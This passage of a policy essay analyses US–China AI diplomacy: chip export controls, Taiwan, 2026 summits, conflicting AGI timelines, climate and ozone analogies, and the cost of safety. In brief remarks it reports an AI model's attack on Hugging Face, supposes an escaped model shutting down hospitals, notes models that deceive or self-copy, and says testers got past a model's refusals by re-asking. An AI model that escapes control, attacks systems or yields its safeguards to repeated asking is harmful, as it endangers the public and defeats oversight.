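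The American justification for the controls makes the subjects even harder to separate. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the newest restrictions, warns that advanced AI could help develop weapons of mass destruction and carry out cyberattacks, which also worry negotiators on catastrophic AI risk. A Chinese official can take this to mean that safety requires China to stay behind. Kimmel mentions a recent article in Chinese state media that accused Washington of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade.

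US export controls on chips could also help enforce an agreement, by cutting off supply to a country that broke it. But the threat works only if a country that keeps the agreement can buy the chips. Washington has little left to threaten Beijing with as long as it intends to withhold its best chips whatever Beijing does.

Washington has been willing to bargain over some chips. Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip, to comply with earlier US export rules, but Washington blocked its sale to China in April 2025. That summer, the Trump administration allowed sales again, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick connected the decision to a deal in which China resumed exports of rare-earth magnets. In December 2025, Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200. So chips can be part of a deal, although these deals were about trade and did nothing to make AI safer.

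### Would chips start a war or prevent one?

A blockade of Taiwan would cut the supply of AI chips to both countries. The island imports nearly all its fuel and keeps only about 11 days' worth of natural gas, which generates a large part of its electricity, so China could stop the chip factories without firing at them. American companies would lose the most new chips because they buy the most. They could keep using the chips they had, but a company with one million that planned to have two million a year later would stay at one million. Chinese companies would lose new American chips and the ordinary processors they buy from TSMC, but they would still have Huawei's chips.

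The Cairo Review essay argues that this difference could tempt Beijing to act against Taiwan. If Chinese leaders believed that American companies were close to AGI, and that whoever built it first would dominate the other, they might act when they otherwise wouldn't have, because stopping TSMC would cut off the leader's supply of chips. Export controls make the temptation stronger. Suppose, with invented figures, that TSMC makes 6 million AI chips a year, 4 million for American companies and 2 million for Chinese companies. If it shut down, China would lose half as many chips as the United States. If export controls meant that all 6 million went to American companies, China would lose none.

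Timing is a serious weakness in this argument. If AGI were a few months away, American companies could probably finish it with the chips they already had. If it were ten years away, they would have time to build factories elsewhere. An attack would help only if AGI were in between, and Beijing would have to guess the timing correctly while risking war with a nuclear power. The essay also offers no evidence that Chinese leaders think this way. It suggests that officials in Beijing know about the American belief in a decisive lead but probably haven't thought through its implications.

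Some people think Taiwan's chip industry protects it from a Chinese attack, an idea known as the "silicon shield". Chinese manufacturers need Taiwanese chips for phones, cars and computers. If the Chinese army captured TSMC's factories intact, it could not keep them running for long without Dutch spare parts, Japanese chemicals and American software. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would reduce China's economic output by nearly 17 percent in the first year and America's by nearly 7 percent. The United States also has a stronger reason to defend Taiwan because it relies on the island's chips.

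Governments sometimes accept large economic losses for territory, as Russia did when it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Much of the estimated damage would also come from a general collapse of trade, so the prospect of it would deter China about as well even if Taiwan made no AI chips. The export controls have already weakened the part of the deterrent that depends on AI, because China has less to lose from the destruction of factories that may not supply it.

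Both arguments therefore imply that tighter chip export controls raise the risk of war, because they give Beijing less to lose in one and a bigger American lead to worry about. This is a reason to sell China more chips, but probably not a decisive one, since the same chips would strengthen China's army and help its companies race to develop AI. Beijing wanted Taiwan long before anyone made AI chips there, so chips seem more likely to affect the timing of a crisis, or how far each side is willing to take it, than to cause a war by themselves.

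### New restrictions on the way to Shenzhen

On 16 November 2026, as Trump began his trip to meet Xi in Shenzhen, his administration restricted China's access to AI chips again. Chinese companies that could not import Nvidia's best chips had been using them in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand, according to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026). The companies sent their data to a data centre abroad, trained a model there and downloaded it.

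Under the new rule, a data centre anywhere in the world needs an American licence to provide companies based in China with large amounts of computing power from advanced chips. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", the official measure of a chip's speed. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. That is too few to train a frontier model in a reasonable time today, but as training becomes more efficient, the threshold, like other limits on computing power, will have to be lowered repeatedly to stay as strict.

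Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts. It also requires licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where Washington sees a high risk that someone will pass them on to China. American companies operating in those five countries are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.

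The part that affects Taiwan most directly covers chip factories and packaging companies. Since early 2025, they have had to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise. For example, an approved packaging company can confirm that the chip has too few transistors to be restricted. According to Morrison Foerster, the new rule leaves fewer ways to rebut the presumption, depending on where the chip's designer or the designer's parent company is based. The purpose is to stop Chinese designers from getting AI chips made abroad, as Huawei did.

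*China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls and that Beijing promised to take any countermeasures it considered necessary. The restrictions took effect on 19 November, the day the presidents met. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two still held hands and hugged briefly.

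The timing may look like an attempt to put pressure on Xi, and Reuters observes that Trump often threatens or punishes Beijing over technology before such meetings. But there were domestic reasons too. Journalists had reported that the Commerce Department was ignoring the smuggling of Nvidia chips into China, and Lutnick was under intense pressure to act. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, although the bureau belongs to Lutnick's department. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.)

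### Taiwan at the summits of 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and Xi brought up Taiwan each time. In Beijing in May, he warned that the two countries could "come into conflict" if Washington mishandled the issue, according to ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026).

According to the Chinese account, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi said at the White House on 24 September that he hoped the United States would hold to "opposing" Taiwanese independence, which he called a foundation for US–China cooperation. In the same conversation, he said the two countries could continue their dialogue on AI and should work together to prevent its misuse. The American fact sheet included an agreement to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Yonhap, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication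 channel*, 2026) but did not mention Taiwan (Focus Taiwan, *White House fact sheet omits Taiwan in Xi-Trump talks*, 2026).

AI and Taiwan came up together again in Shenzhen. Xi asked for closer coordination on AI safety risks, then told Trump to "do the right thing" on Taiwan and avoid major disruptions to relations. Trump replied that the United States "does not support" Taiwanese independence, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). This is long-standing American wording, and weaker than the "opposing" that Xi had asked for in September. Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026) noted that Taiwan's government had said hours earlier that the island was not the focus of the meeting.

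Taiwan did not keep the two countries from talking about AI in 2026. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) says the September meeting launched the AI dialogue but left the disputes over Taiwan and technology unresolved. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that the leaders reached an understanding on human control of military AI at Shenzhen, even as Washington was tightening its restrictions.

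This is fairly good evidence that the two governments can talk about AI during a dispute over chips, because Beijing came to the meeting even though the new restrictions were a real provocation. It is weaker evidence about Taiwan, because nothing like Pelosi's visit happened in 2026. Congress approved a $14 billion package of missiles, air defences and other weapons for Taiwan in January, but Trump avoided an obvious provocation by not giving his final approval before the Shenzhen meeting. He had called the deal a possible "negotiating chip".

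If Trump does approve the weapons, the AI dialogue will face a harder test. China suspended climate talks in 2022, only nine months after the two countries' joint declaration in Glasgow, which had also suggested that climate cooperation could survive their other disputes. The AI dialogue has also not yet had to address a limit on computing power, which would bring Taiwan's chip factories into the negotiations even if Beijing didn't raise the subject of Taiwan.

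### Arizona and Huawei

Both countries are trying to depend less on Taiwan. TSMC's first factory in Arizona began mass production in late 2024, and the company expects a second to do so in 2027. In March 2025, it raised its planned investment in the United States to $165 billion. Taiwan's economics ministry approved $44 billion of TSMC's American investments between 2020 and September 2026, according to Focus Taiwan.

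TSMC has said that the first two factories will eventually make more than 600,000 wafers a year. If each wafer had room for 60 chips the size of the H100 and half of them worked, that would be 18 million working chips a year, almost as many as the 20.2 million frontier AI chips Epoch AI counted worldwide. The actual number will be much lower, because Nvidia's newer AI chips each need two pieces of silicon about that size, and Apple and other companies want many of the wafers for their own products.

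Packaging is a further obstacle. Nvidia celebrated its first Arizona-made wafer for its newer AI chips in October 2025, but the chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. Amkor, an American packaging company, expects its own Arizona plant to start production in early 2028. Until American plants can package chips in large volumes, a blockade of Taiwan would also hold up most of the AI chips made in the United States. TSMC expects Arizona to have about 30 percent of its most advanced capacity once its planned construction there is finished, so most of the rest would still be in Taiwan.

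China is further behind. Huawei's chips come mainly from SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer that works without ASML's best machines, which makes production slower and more wasteful. A senior American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported a few months later that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip in 2026. On paper, that chip is about four-fifths as fast as an H100. Even if Huawei met its target, its 2026 output would equal only about 3 percent of the chips in Epoch AI's count. Huawei also needs high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese companies are only beginning to make. It has announced new AI chips for every year through 2028.

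Taiwan will therefore probably remain central to any limit on computing power that the two governments could agree on before about 2028. After that, its importance may decline if China makes enough good chips of its own. China would then have less reason to demand American chips, which would help the talks, but Washington would have less to offer or withhold, and inspectors could no longer count most of the world's AI chips from TSMC's records.

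The island might be less safe, because China would have less to lose from destroying TSMC's factories and the United States would have less reason to defend them. Taiwan's government is aware of the danger and requires TSMC to keep its overseas factories at least one generation of technology behind those at home.

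## Do scientific disagreement and speed make agreement harder?

Experts' guesses about when AI will become dangerous differ by decades, so it is unclear whether Taiwan will become less important soon enough to help AI talks. Climate negotiators have had better evidence and more time.

*Comparative Analysis of Long-Term Governance Problems* (Ojanen, 2024) concluded that climate change might be a harder problem than catastrophic AI risk. Ojanen, a researcher at the University of Turku in Finland, compared the two on eight attributes that affect how governments deal with them. The rough comparison that follows applies those attributes to what people know in late 2026.

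| Attribute | Climate change | Catastrophic AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific certainty | Scientists agree on the cause | Experts disagree about how likely it is |
| Spatiality (where causes and harms are) | Every country emits, and every country suffers | A few companies cause most of the risk, and the harm could be anywhere |
| Temporality (when the harm comes) | Over decades and centuries | Perhaps within a few years |
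| Linearity (whether harm grows in step with its cause) | Mostly, apart from tipping points | Perhaps not, if there is a point where people lose control |
| Path dependence (how hard it is to turn back) | Power stations last for decades, and carbon dioxide for centuries | Nobody can recall an open-weight model |
| Accountability | Billions of emitters, many of them dead | A few developers that anyone can name |
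| Capacity to address | Clean energy works and is getting cheaper | Nobody has a reliable way to control very capable AI |
| Costs | Large investments now, lower fuel bills later | Delayed benefits and perhaps a weaker army |

AI looks easier to govern in some respects and harder in others. Ojanen's conclusion depends mainly on timing. Closing a coal plant costs today's workers and electricity customers money, while most of the benefit goes to children and people not yet born, who cannot vote or offer to help pay. Economists usually give future damage less weight than present damage, which makes the conflict worse. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, preventing $1,000 of damage a century from now is worth about $52 today, while preventing it three years from now is worth about $915. Düvel lists short election cycles and trade-offs between generations among the main obstacles to governing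 long-term problems.

An AI catastrophe could hit the same people who would make sacrifices to prevent it, so the conflict between generations is less obvious than with climate change, but it still exists. A pause in AI development might delay medical advances by several years, which would harm an 80-year-old with cancer far more than a healthy teenager. If a catastrophe were 60 years away, AI would be much more like climate change.

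Ojanen finds that climate change may be harder for any society to deal with, but none of the eight attributes is about rivalry between countries, so AI could still be harder for two rivals to agree on. Ojanen also finds that both problems could become irreversible in extreme cases, through climate tipping points or AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, and recommends precaution because nobody knows how likely those cases are.

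### Thermometers and guesses

By the 2010s the planet was about 1.1°C warmer than in the late nineteenth century, and scientists know that people caused the warming. Coal and oil are so old that their carbon has lost its carbon-14, a radioactive form of the element, and the share of carbon-14 in the air fell as people burned more of them. The lower atmosphere has warmed while the upper atmosphere has cooled, which scientists would expect from greenhouse gases but not from a brighter sun. In 2021 the IPCC called it "unequivocal" that people had warmed the planet.

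Scientists are less sure how much warming is still to come. In 1979 an American panel estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C. The IPCC's likely range in 2021 was 2.5 to 4°C. It took more than 40 years of research to halve the range, but governments could tell before then that temperatures were rising.

Nobody can measure catastrophic AI risk like this, because no AI catastrophe has happened. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that affects about a tenth of the world's population, and cites a database of more than 1,000 incidents in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, such as crashes of self-driving cars and unfair hiring decisions. These smaller failures are weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, and so is the fact that none has happened yet. If the chance of a catastrophe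 had been 10 percent a year since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the world would still have had about a two-in-three chance of four years without one (0.9⁴ = 0.66). The models have also changed so much in that time that the early years are a poor guide to the next one.

AI experts therefore rely heavily on argument and judgement, and they disagree. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the question's wording, saw at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

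Some experts and officials in both the United States and China worry about AI escaping human control or rapidly improving itself, so the disagreement does not divide neatly by country. Wasil and Durgin (2024) collected public statements of these concerns in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*. A Chinese standards committee, for example, told companies to be careful with models that can deceive people or copy themselves. Wasil and Durgin looked specifically for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so their collection does not show how many influential people in either country share these fears.

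### 2027 or 2050?

Two forecasts from 2026 indicate how far apart informed people are about timing. On 10 November, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that modelled Anthropic's training delay, brought its dates forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. Less than three months earlier, even the most bullish of them had given this only a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029.

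The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a much slower forecast from a panel surveyed in April and May. The panel included AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events.

| | AI Futures Project, November | Forecasting Research Institute, April–May |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost |
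| Condition | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Most of the panel agrees before 2100 that such AI exists |
| Forecast | 35–65 percent chance before 2028 | Median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters |

Different definitions do not explain the gap, since the AI Futures Project's milestone sounds harder to reach. The institute's dates also assume that the milestone will be reached this century, which the median expert considered 80 percent likely. Without that assumption, the chance of reaching it by 2050 is closer to 40 percent. The experts also disagreed with one another, and the median expert gave a 25 percent chance that it would arrive by 2039 and the same chance that it would arrive after 2065.

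Neither group has an excellent forecasting record. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the AI Futures Project's best-known scenario with events and found that progress on the things that could be measured had been about 65 percent as fast as predicted. By July, newer data had raised this to about 75 percent. The institute's panel instead expected progress to be too slow. Its median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. While the survey was still open, a test put a preview of Claude Mythos at 3.1 hours, with more than seven months of the year left. The panel also answered before the autumn's evidence of faster progress, so some members might give earlier dates today.

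This disagreement lets officials choose which experts to cite. An official who wants to avoid limits can cite a respectable panel that sees no hurry, and one who wants to race can cite a respectable group that expects the decisive year to be 2027. The doubt about AI is real, whereas oil companies had to spend money to make the causes of global warming look more doubtful than they were.

But scientific agreement alone doesn't produce cooperation. The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice, and the evidence of warming was stronger the second time.

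### Who writes the science down?

Governments founded the IPCC in 1988 so that they would not each have to rely on their own experts. Hundreds of scientists volunteer to write its assessments, which each take six or seven years. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that governments help choose the questions, comment on drafts and approve the summary for policymakers, while the scientists are responsible for assessing the evidence.

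At an IPCC approval meeting, government delegates go through the summary line by line and adjust the wording until nobody objects, though the scientists can refuse a change that contradicts the underlying chapters. This is slow and gives a country such as Saudi Arabia a chance to weaken a sentence about oil, but it also makes it awkward for a government to dispute a finding that its own delegates accepted. Even so, in December 2018 the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let a UN climate conference "welcome" an IPCC report whose summary governments had approved two months earlier.

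AI has two newer equivalents, the International AI Safety Report and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Governments commissioned the report at a 2023 summit in Britain that both the United States and China attended. About 100 experts write it, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. About 30 governments nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but the writers decide what goes in. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel with Maria Ressa.

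| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments' part | Approve the summary line by line | Nominate advisers | Appoint the members, but do not approve the reports |
| How often | Every six or seven years | About once a year | Once a year, with shorter briefs in between |
| United States | Ordered out in January 2026 | Backed the first edition but not the second | Voted against appointing the members |
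| China | Takes part | Backed both editions | Voted for appointing the members |

In February 2026, the UN General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting no, and the American delegate called the panel an overreach by the UN. So China now supports all three bodies and the United States supports none, although American scientists contribute to all three. This is a more basic problem for the "IPCC for AI" idea than the quality of its science, because a shared set of facts is of little help in talks between two governments if one of them rejects the body that compiles it.

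The quarrel extends beyond Washington and Beijing. On 25 November 2026 a UN committee approved a Russian draft supporting the panel and the UN's AI governance meetings, the Russian legal news agency RAPSI reported. The vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the European Union and the United States objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Mills (2026) reports in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* that China has called for rules centred on the UN in a document named after the city of Xiong'an.

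The AI panel's independence is partly deliberate. Tony Oweke, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article, had negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries. He recalls that those countries wanted governments to have more say, while richer countries fiercely opposed any route for political influence. Nearly everyone also wanted to keep technology companies at a distance, but four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for large American tech firms.

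Independence also makes the panel faster. An IPCC-style cycle would be too slow for AI. *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, reports the panel's finding that the complexity of tasks AI can do doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it grows 3 to 8 times in a year and more than 1,000 times over a six-year IPCC cycle, so even an annual report describes models that developers have long since surpassed.

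The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, released in July as the panel's first, warns that policymakers need scientific evidence, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. Bengio said that science currently cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, as quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). That is a good reason for caution, but nobody can tell governments how capable a model may safely become. Negotiators therefore have much less to work with than in climate talks, where a carbon budget estimates how many more tonnes can be emitted.

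### Two years of progress in one

The best public evidence about the speed of AI research comes from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing employees and studying internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear goals. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

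The estimate rests partly on an index that combines many test scores into one number. Anthropic's models used to gain about 15 points a year on this index and now gain about 29, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a large Chinese news site. That is 1.9 times as fast (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI's help with the research caused perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues took 80 percent of the extra 0.9, which is about 0.7, and concluded that AI alone would make progress roughly 1.7 times as fast. This surprised them more than anything else and was their main reason for changing their dates.

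The acceleration is harder to see from outside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of the speedup was 1.4 times, instead of 1.9, when it included models from all developers. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) accepts that, judging only by released models, one could argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump when Mythos appeared. The unreleased models make that argument untenable. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help other developers go faster. Beijing is therefore being asked to treat the acceleration as urgent when it mostly cannot see it.

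Even people with the same private data can disagree about whether AI has crossed a risk threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. If a company and a friendly reviewer cannot agree on this, two rival governments would probably find it harder. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, also of METR, warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that measuring what the models can do is not getting easier.

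Speed should strengthen the motive to cooperate, because even politicians who discount the far future have reason to care about a risk they may face in office. When Obama announced his climate target in 2014, the deadline was 2025, eight years after he would leave office. Trump's term ends in January 2029. If Lifland and colleagues are right that AI will overtake the best human researchers in 2027, Trump and Xi will both be in power when it happens, and either could be blamed for a catastrophe or killed in it.

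Rapid progress brings the rewards of winning the AI race closer, along with the danger. A leader who expects a catastrophe during his term also expects a victory during his term, so short timelines make his decision more urgent but don't favor agreement unless he thinks the catastrophe is likely enough. Short timelines probably help most with a government that already takes the danger seriously.

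The speed of AI development also leaves less time for the repeated attempts that climate diplomacy depended on. In the 23 years between the UN climate convention and the Paris Agreement, governments learned over many summits what the others would refuse and gave up on binding targets. If an AI summit failed as badly as Copenhagen and governments waited six years to try again, developers working at the doubled pace METR reported would make as much progress in that time as they used to make in twelve years.

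Diplomats can work much faster when their leaders want a result. In July 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators took less than two weeks to finish the treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. But they had been arguing about tests since 1958, so they already knew most of each other's positions and had drafts ready. To prepare for AI in the same way, officials would draft an agreement to pause before they know whether they want one.

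### Would an AI accident work like the ozone hole?

Some people expect governments to act on AI only after a frightening accident. The hopeful precedent is the hole in the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In May 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third in spring. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs, chemicals used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. In 1990 they agreed to stop using CFCs altogether and set up a fund to help poorer countries. China joined the protocol in 1991.

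The Antarctic ozone hole surely made voters and ministers more nervous, but it was not the only reason governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol. Two chemists had worked out in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone, and the United States banned them in most spray cans in 1978. When governments signed the protocol in September 1987, scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused the hole. The decisive measurements came from aircraft flying over Antarctica that same month. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that negotiators had relied on models of the whole ozone layer and left Antarctica out because the cause of the hole was still uncertain.

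This is encouraging for AI in one respect, since governments acted on a danger they did not fully understand. But they also had unusually good reasons to act. The US Environmental Protection Agency put the cost to Americans at about $21 billion and the benefit, mostly from avoided skin cancers, at more than $1 trillion, even if no other country joined. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, also expected to be able to sell substitutes.

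No AI developer has a substitute for more capable AI. A refrigerator with a different gas keeps food just as cold, but a country that gave up its best models would lose whatever those models could do. The ozone hole also implicated a whole class of chemicals, wherever people released them, whereas an AI accident would implicate one company's model, and its competitors would explain why theirs were different. If the accident happened in China, many Americans would take it as evidence that Chinese developers were careless and that the United States needed to stay ahead.

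An AI accident may also be the wrong size to prompt an agreement. The ozone hole frightened people but developed slowly enough to leave time for a remedy. An AI accident might easily be too small to change anyone's mind. The nearest thing to a warning so far is the OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, and METR has investigated how the AI agents involved behaved. Two months later, the two governments agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel, but there is no good evidence that the attack was the reason, and neither government limited the development of such models. An accident could also be too large, since, as Grey and Segerie point out, nobody can learn from a catastrophe that humanity does not recover from.

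An accident would also not reveal where the dangerous threshold lies, and uncertainty about the threshold is what ruined cooperation in the Magdeburg experiments. But it could change what each government believes about the danger and about the other's beliefs. If a model that had escaped its developer shut down hospitals in both Ohio and Wuhan, Washington would no longer have to wonder whether Beijing took the risk seriously. For two countries in something like a stag hunt, that assurance could be enough to make restraint sensible.

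The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had roughly this effect on the United States and the Soviet Union. Within ten months they set up a hotline between their capitals and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests. Neither agreement limited how many weapons they could build, and their combined arsenal kept growing until 1986.

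## What could make AI talks easier than climate talks?

AI's speed, secrecy and military value make it harder than climate change for two rivals to negotiate about, but some of its other features should help. The people who would make sacrifices to restrain AI may live to benefit from it, and large clusters of chips are fairly easy to count. Few countries build the most capable models, safety work costs little compared with replacing the world's power stations, and no country yet owes another for past damage. The US and Chinese governments both fear criminals and terrorists who use AI, as well as AI that nobody controls. Each would also gain by making its own AI safer, even if the other did nothing.

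### Two countries instead of two hundred

China emits 32 percent of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and the United States 13 percent, according to *Global carbon budget* (2026) from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. If both stopped, the rest of the world would still emit about 21 billion tonnes a year. Countries that each emit less than 2 percent of the world total together emitted 32.8 percent in 2024, slightly more than China, according to The Guardian's *Small-emitting nations account for 32% of global emissions* (2026), though many of them can claim that their own emissions hardly matter.

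AI development is much more concentrated. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, uses a hand-picked list of models that advanced the field or attracted wide attention. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate where the world's AI chips have ended up.

| | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, 2026 | 13% | 32% | 55% |
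| Notable AI models, 2025 | 50 of 95 | 30 of 95 | About 15 of 95 |
| AI computing power added since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | About 18% |

The model counts are approximate because a model with authors in two countries counts for both. Stanford HAI has since raised the American and Chinese figures to 59 and 35. South Korea came third with 5. Britain, France and Canada had one each.

There are also few developers. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba released 42 of the 95 models. Epoch AI tracks how much computing power five leading laboratories use and counts six leading AI firms in China, so the heads of the most important developers could all meet in one room.

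Free-riding is harder when fewer countries are involved. A country with 1 percent of the world's emissions can miss its target without ending the Paris Agreement, but if either party to a two-country AI deal cheats, the deal is over. However, Snidal found that relative gains matter most when there are only two rivals. The two governments also don't build the models themselves. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, points out in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that American AI comes from many competing private companies, so more people have to take part in the talks than in nuclear arms control.

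The bigger problem is that other people soon get abilities that only the leading developers had at first. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute tested two Chinese open-weight models on 70 short hacking tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and on longer attacks against simulated company networks. The models performed about as well as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

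Other estimates for 2026 are similar. Epoch AI put the average lag in general ability at four months, and in October it found a lag of six to seven months in hacking. The true gap may be somewhat wider, because developers can tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests with secret questions.

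These models are also cheap to use. On tasks that both models always completed, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents. V4-Pro sometimes refused to help, but the British testers got around this by asking again. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

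So an agreement between two countries could cover nearly everyone who could be first to build a dangerous model, but perhaps not everyone who has one a year later. Chips also limit the spread less than the table suggests. According to Epoch AI, the leading laboratories probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, which leaves a great deal for others to rent.

But a model spreads this way only if someone publishes it, and the best open-weight models come from a few Chinese companies. If Washington and Beijing agreed that developers should not publish models above some level of danger, they could slow the spread considerably, though they would have only a few months to decide about each new ability. Neither government seems close to such a rule. Xi has not given up on open models, and the White House's voluntary reviews of new models reportedly do not cover open ones, according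 to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### What caution costs

The world invested a record $2.3 trillion in clean energy in 2025, according to figures from the research company BloombergNEF reported in PV Tech's *Global clean energy investment hits record US$2.3 trillion in 2025* (2026). The American share was $378 billion (BloombergNEF, 2026). The global total is still far below the roughly $5.6 trillion a year needed until 2030 to limit warming to 1.5°C, as estimated in OneStop ESG's *Global Energy Transition Investment Reaches $2.3 Trillion in 2025 as Growth Slows*.

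These sums are larger than the real burden, because people get something for the money. Electric vehicles and chargers accounted for $893 billion of the 2025 total, and a driver who buys an electric car doesn't also need a petrol one. But the extra cost of clean energy is still large, and ordinary people notice it. In 2018, a planned rise in fuel taxes in France set off months of protests.

Nobody publishes a comparable total for AI safety, but it is clearly tiny. Olson (2026) suggested in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that everyone working on it might fit on one transatlantic flight. If the plane carried 400 people, and each cost $1 million a year in pay and computing power, the total would be $400 million, or less than a five-thousandth of what the world invests in clean energy. A hundred times that total would be $40 billion, about what Anthropic alone now spends on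 computing power in a year, judging by its third-quarter spending in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

Even if safety is cheap, companies don't buy more of it partly because the delay from a safety test often matters more than the expense. Suppose a developer is four months ahead of its nearest rival and spends one month testing a finished model before using it. The test might cost a few million dollars, but it also uses up a quarter of the developer's lead, a kind of loss that building a solar farm doesn't involve.

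A real slowdown would also be expensive. If Anthropic left all its chips idle for six weeks, it would waste about $4.6 billion, though in practice it could waste less by using most of them to serve customers. Delaying the benefits of the next models would cost more. If better AI would raise American output by 1 percent, a one-year delay would cost about $300 billion, not far below what the United States invested in the energy transition in 2025.

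A long pause in AI development would also cost investors money. Epoch AI estimates that the industry's capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, and much of it makes sense only if models keep improving. A government that proposed a long pause would be asking companies to accept that they had spent some of this money on chips they did not need.

Whether AI talks are easier than climate talks depends on what the two governments want to agree on. Tests, incident reports and better security cost almost nothing compared with climate policy. A long pause in AI development could cost as much as a serious climate policy and, unlike spending on wind farms, would not create anything that earns income.

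### Old emissions and new chips

Climate negotiators have argued about past emissions since the first UN talks. Some of the carbon dioxide that an American steelworks emitted in 1920 is still in the air, so countries that industrialised early have used up much of the room for emissions that others now need. The United States has emitted 25 percent of the carbon dioxide released since 1850 and China 14 percent, according to a rough tally in GlobeChart's *CO₂ Emissions by Country*.

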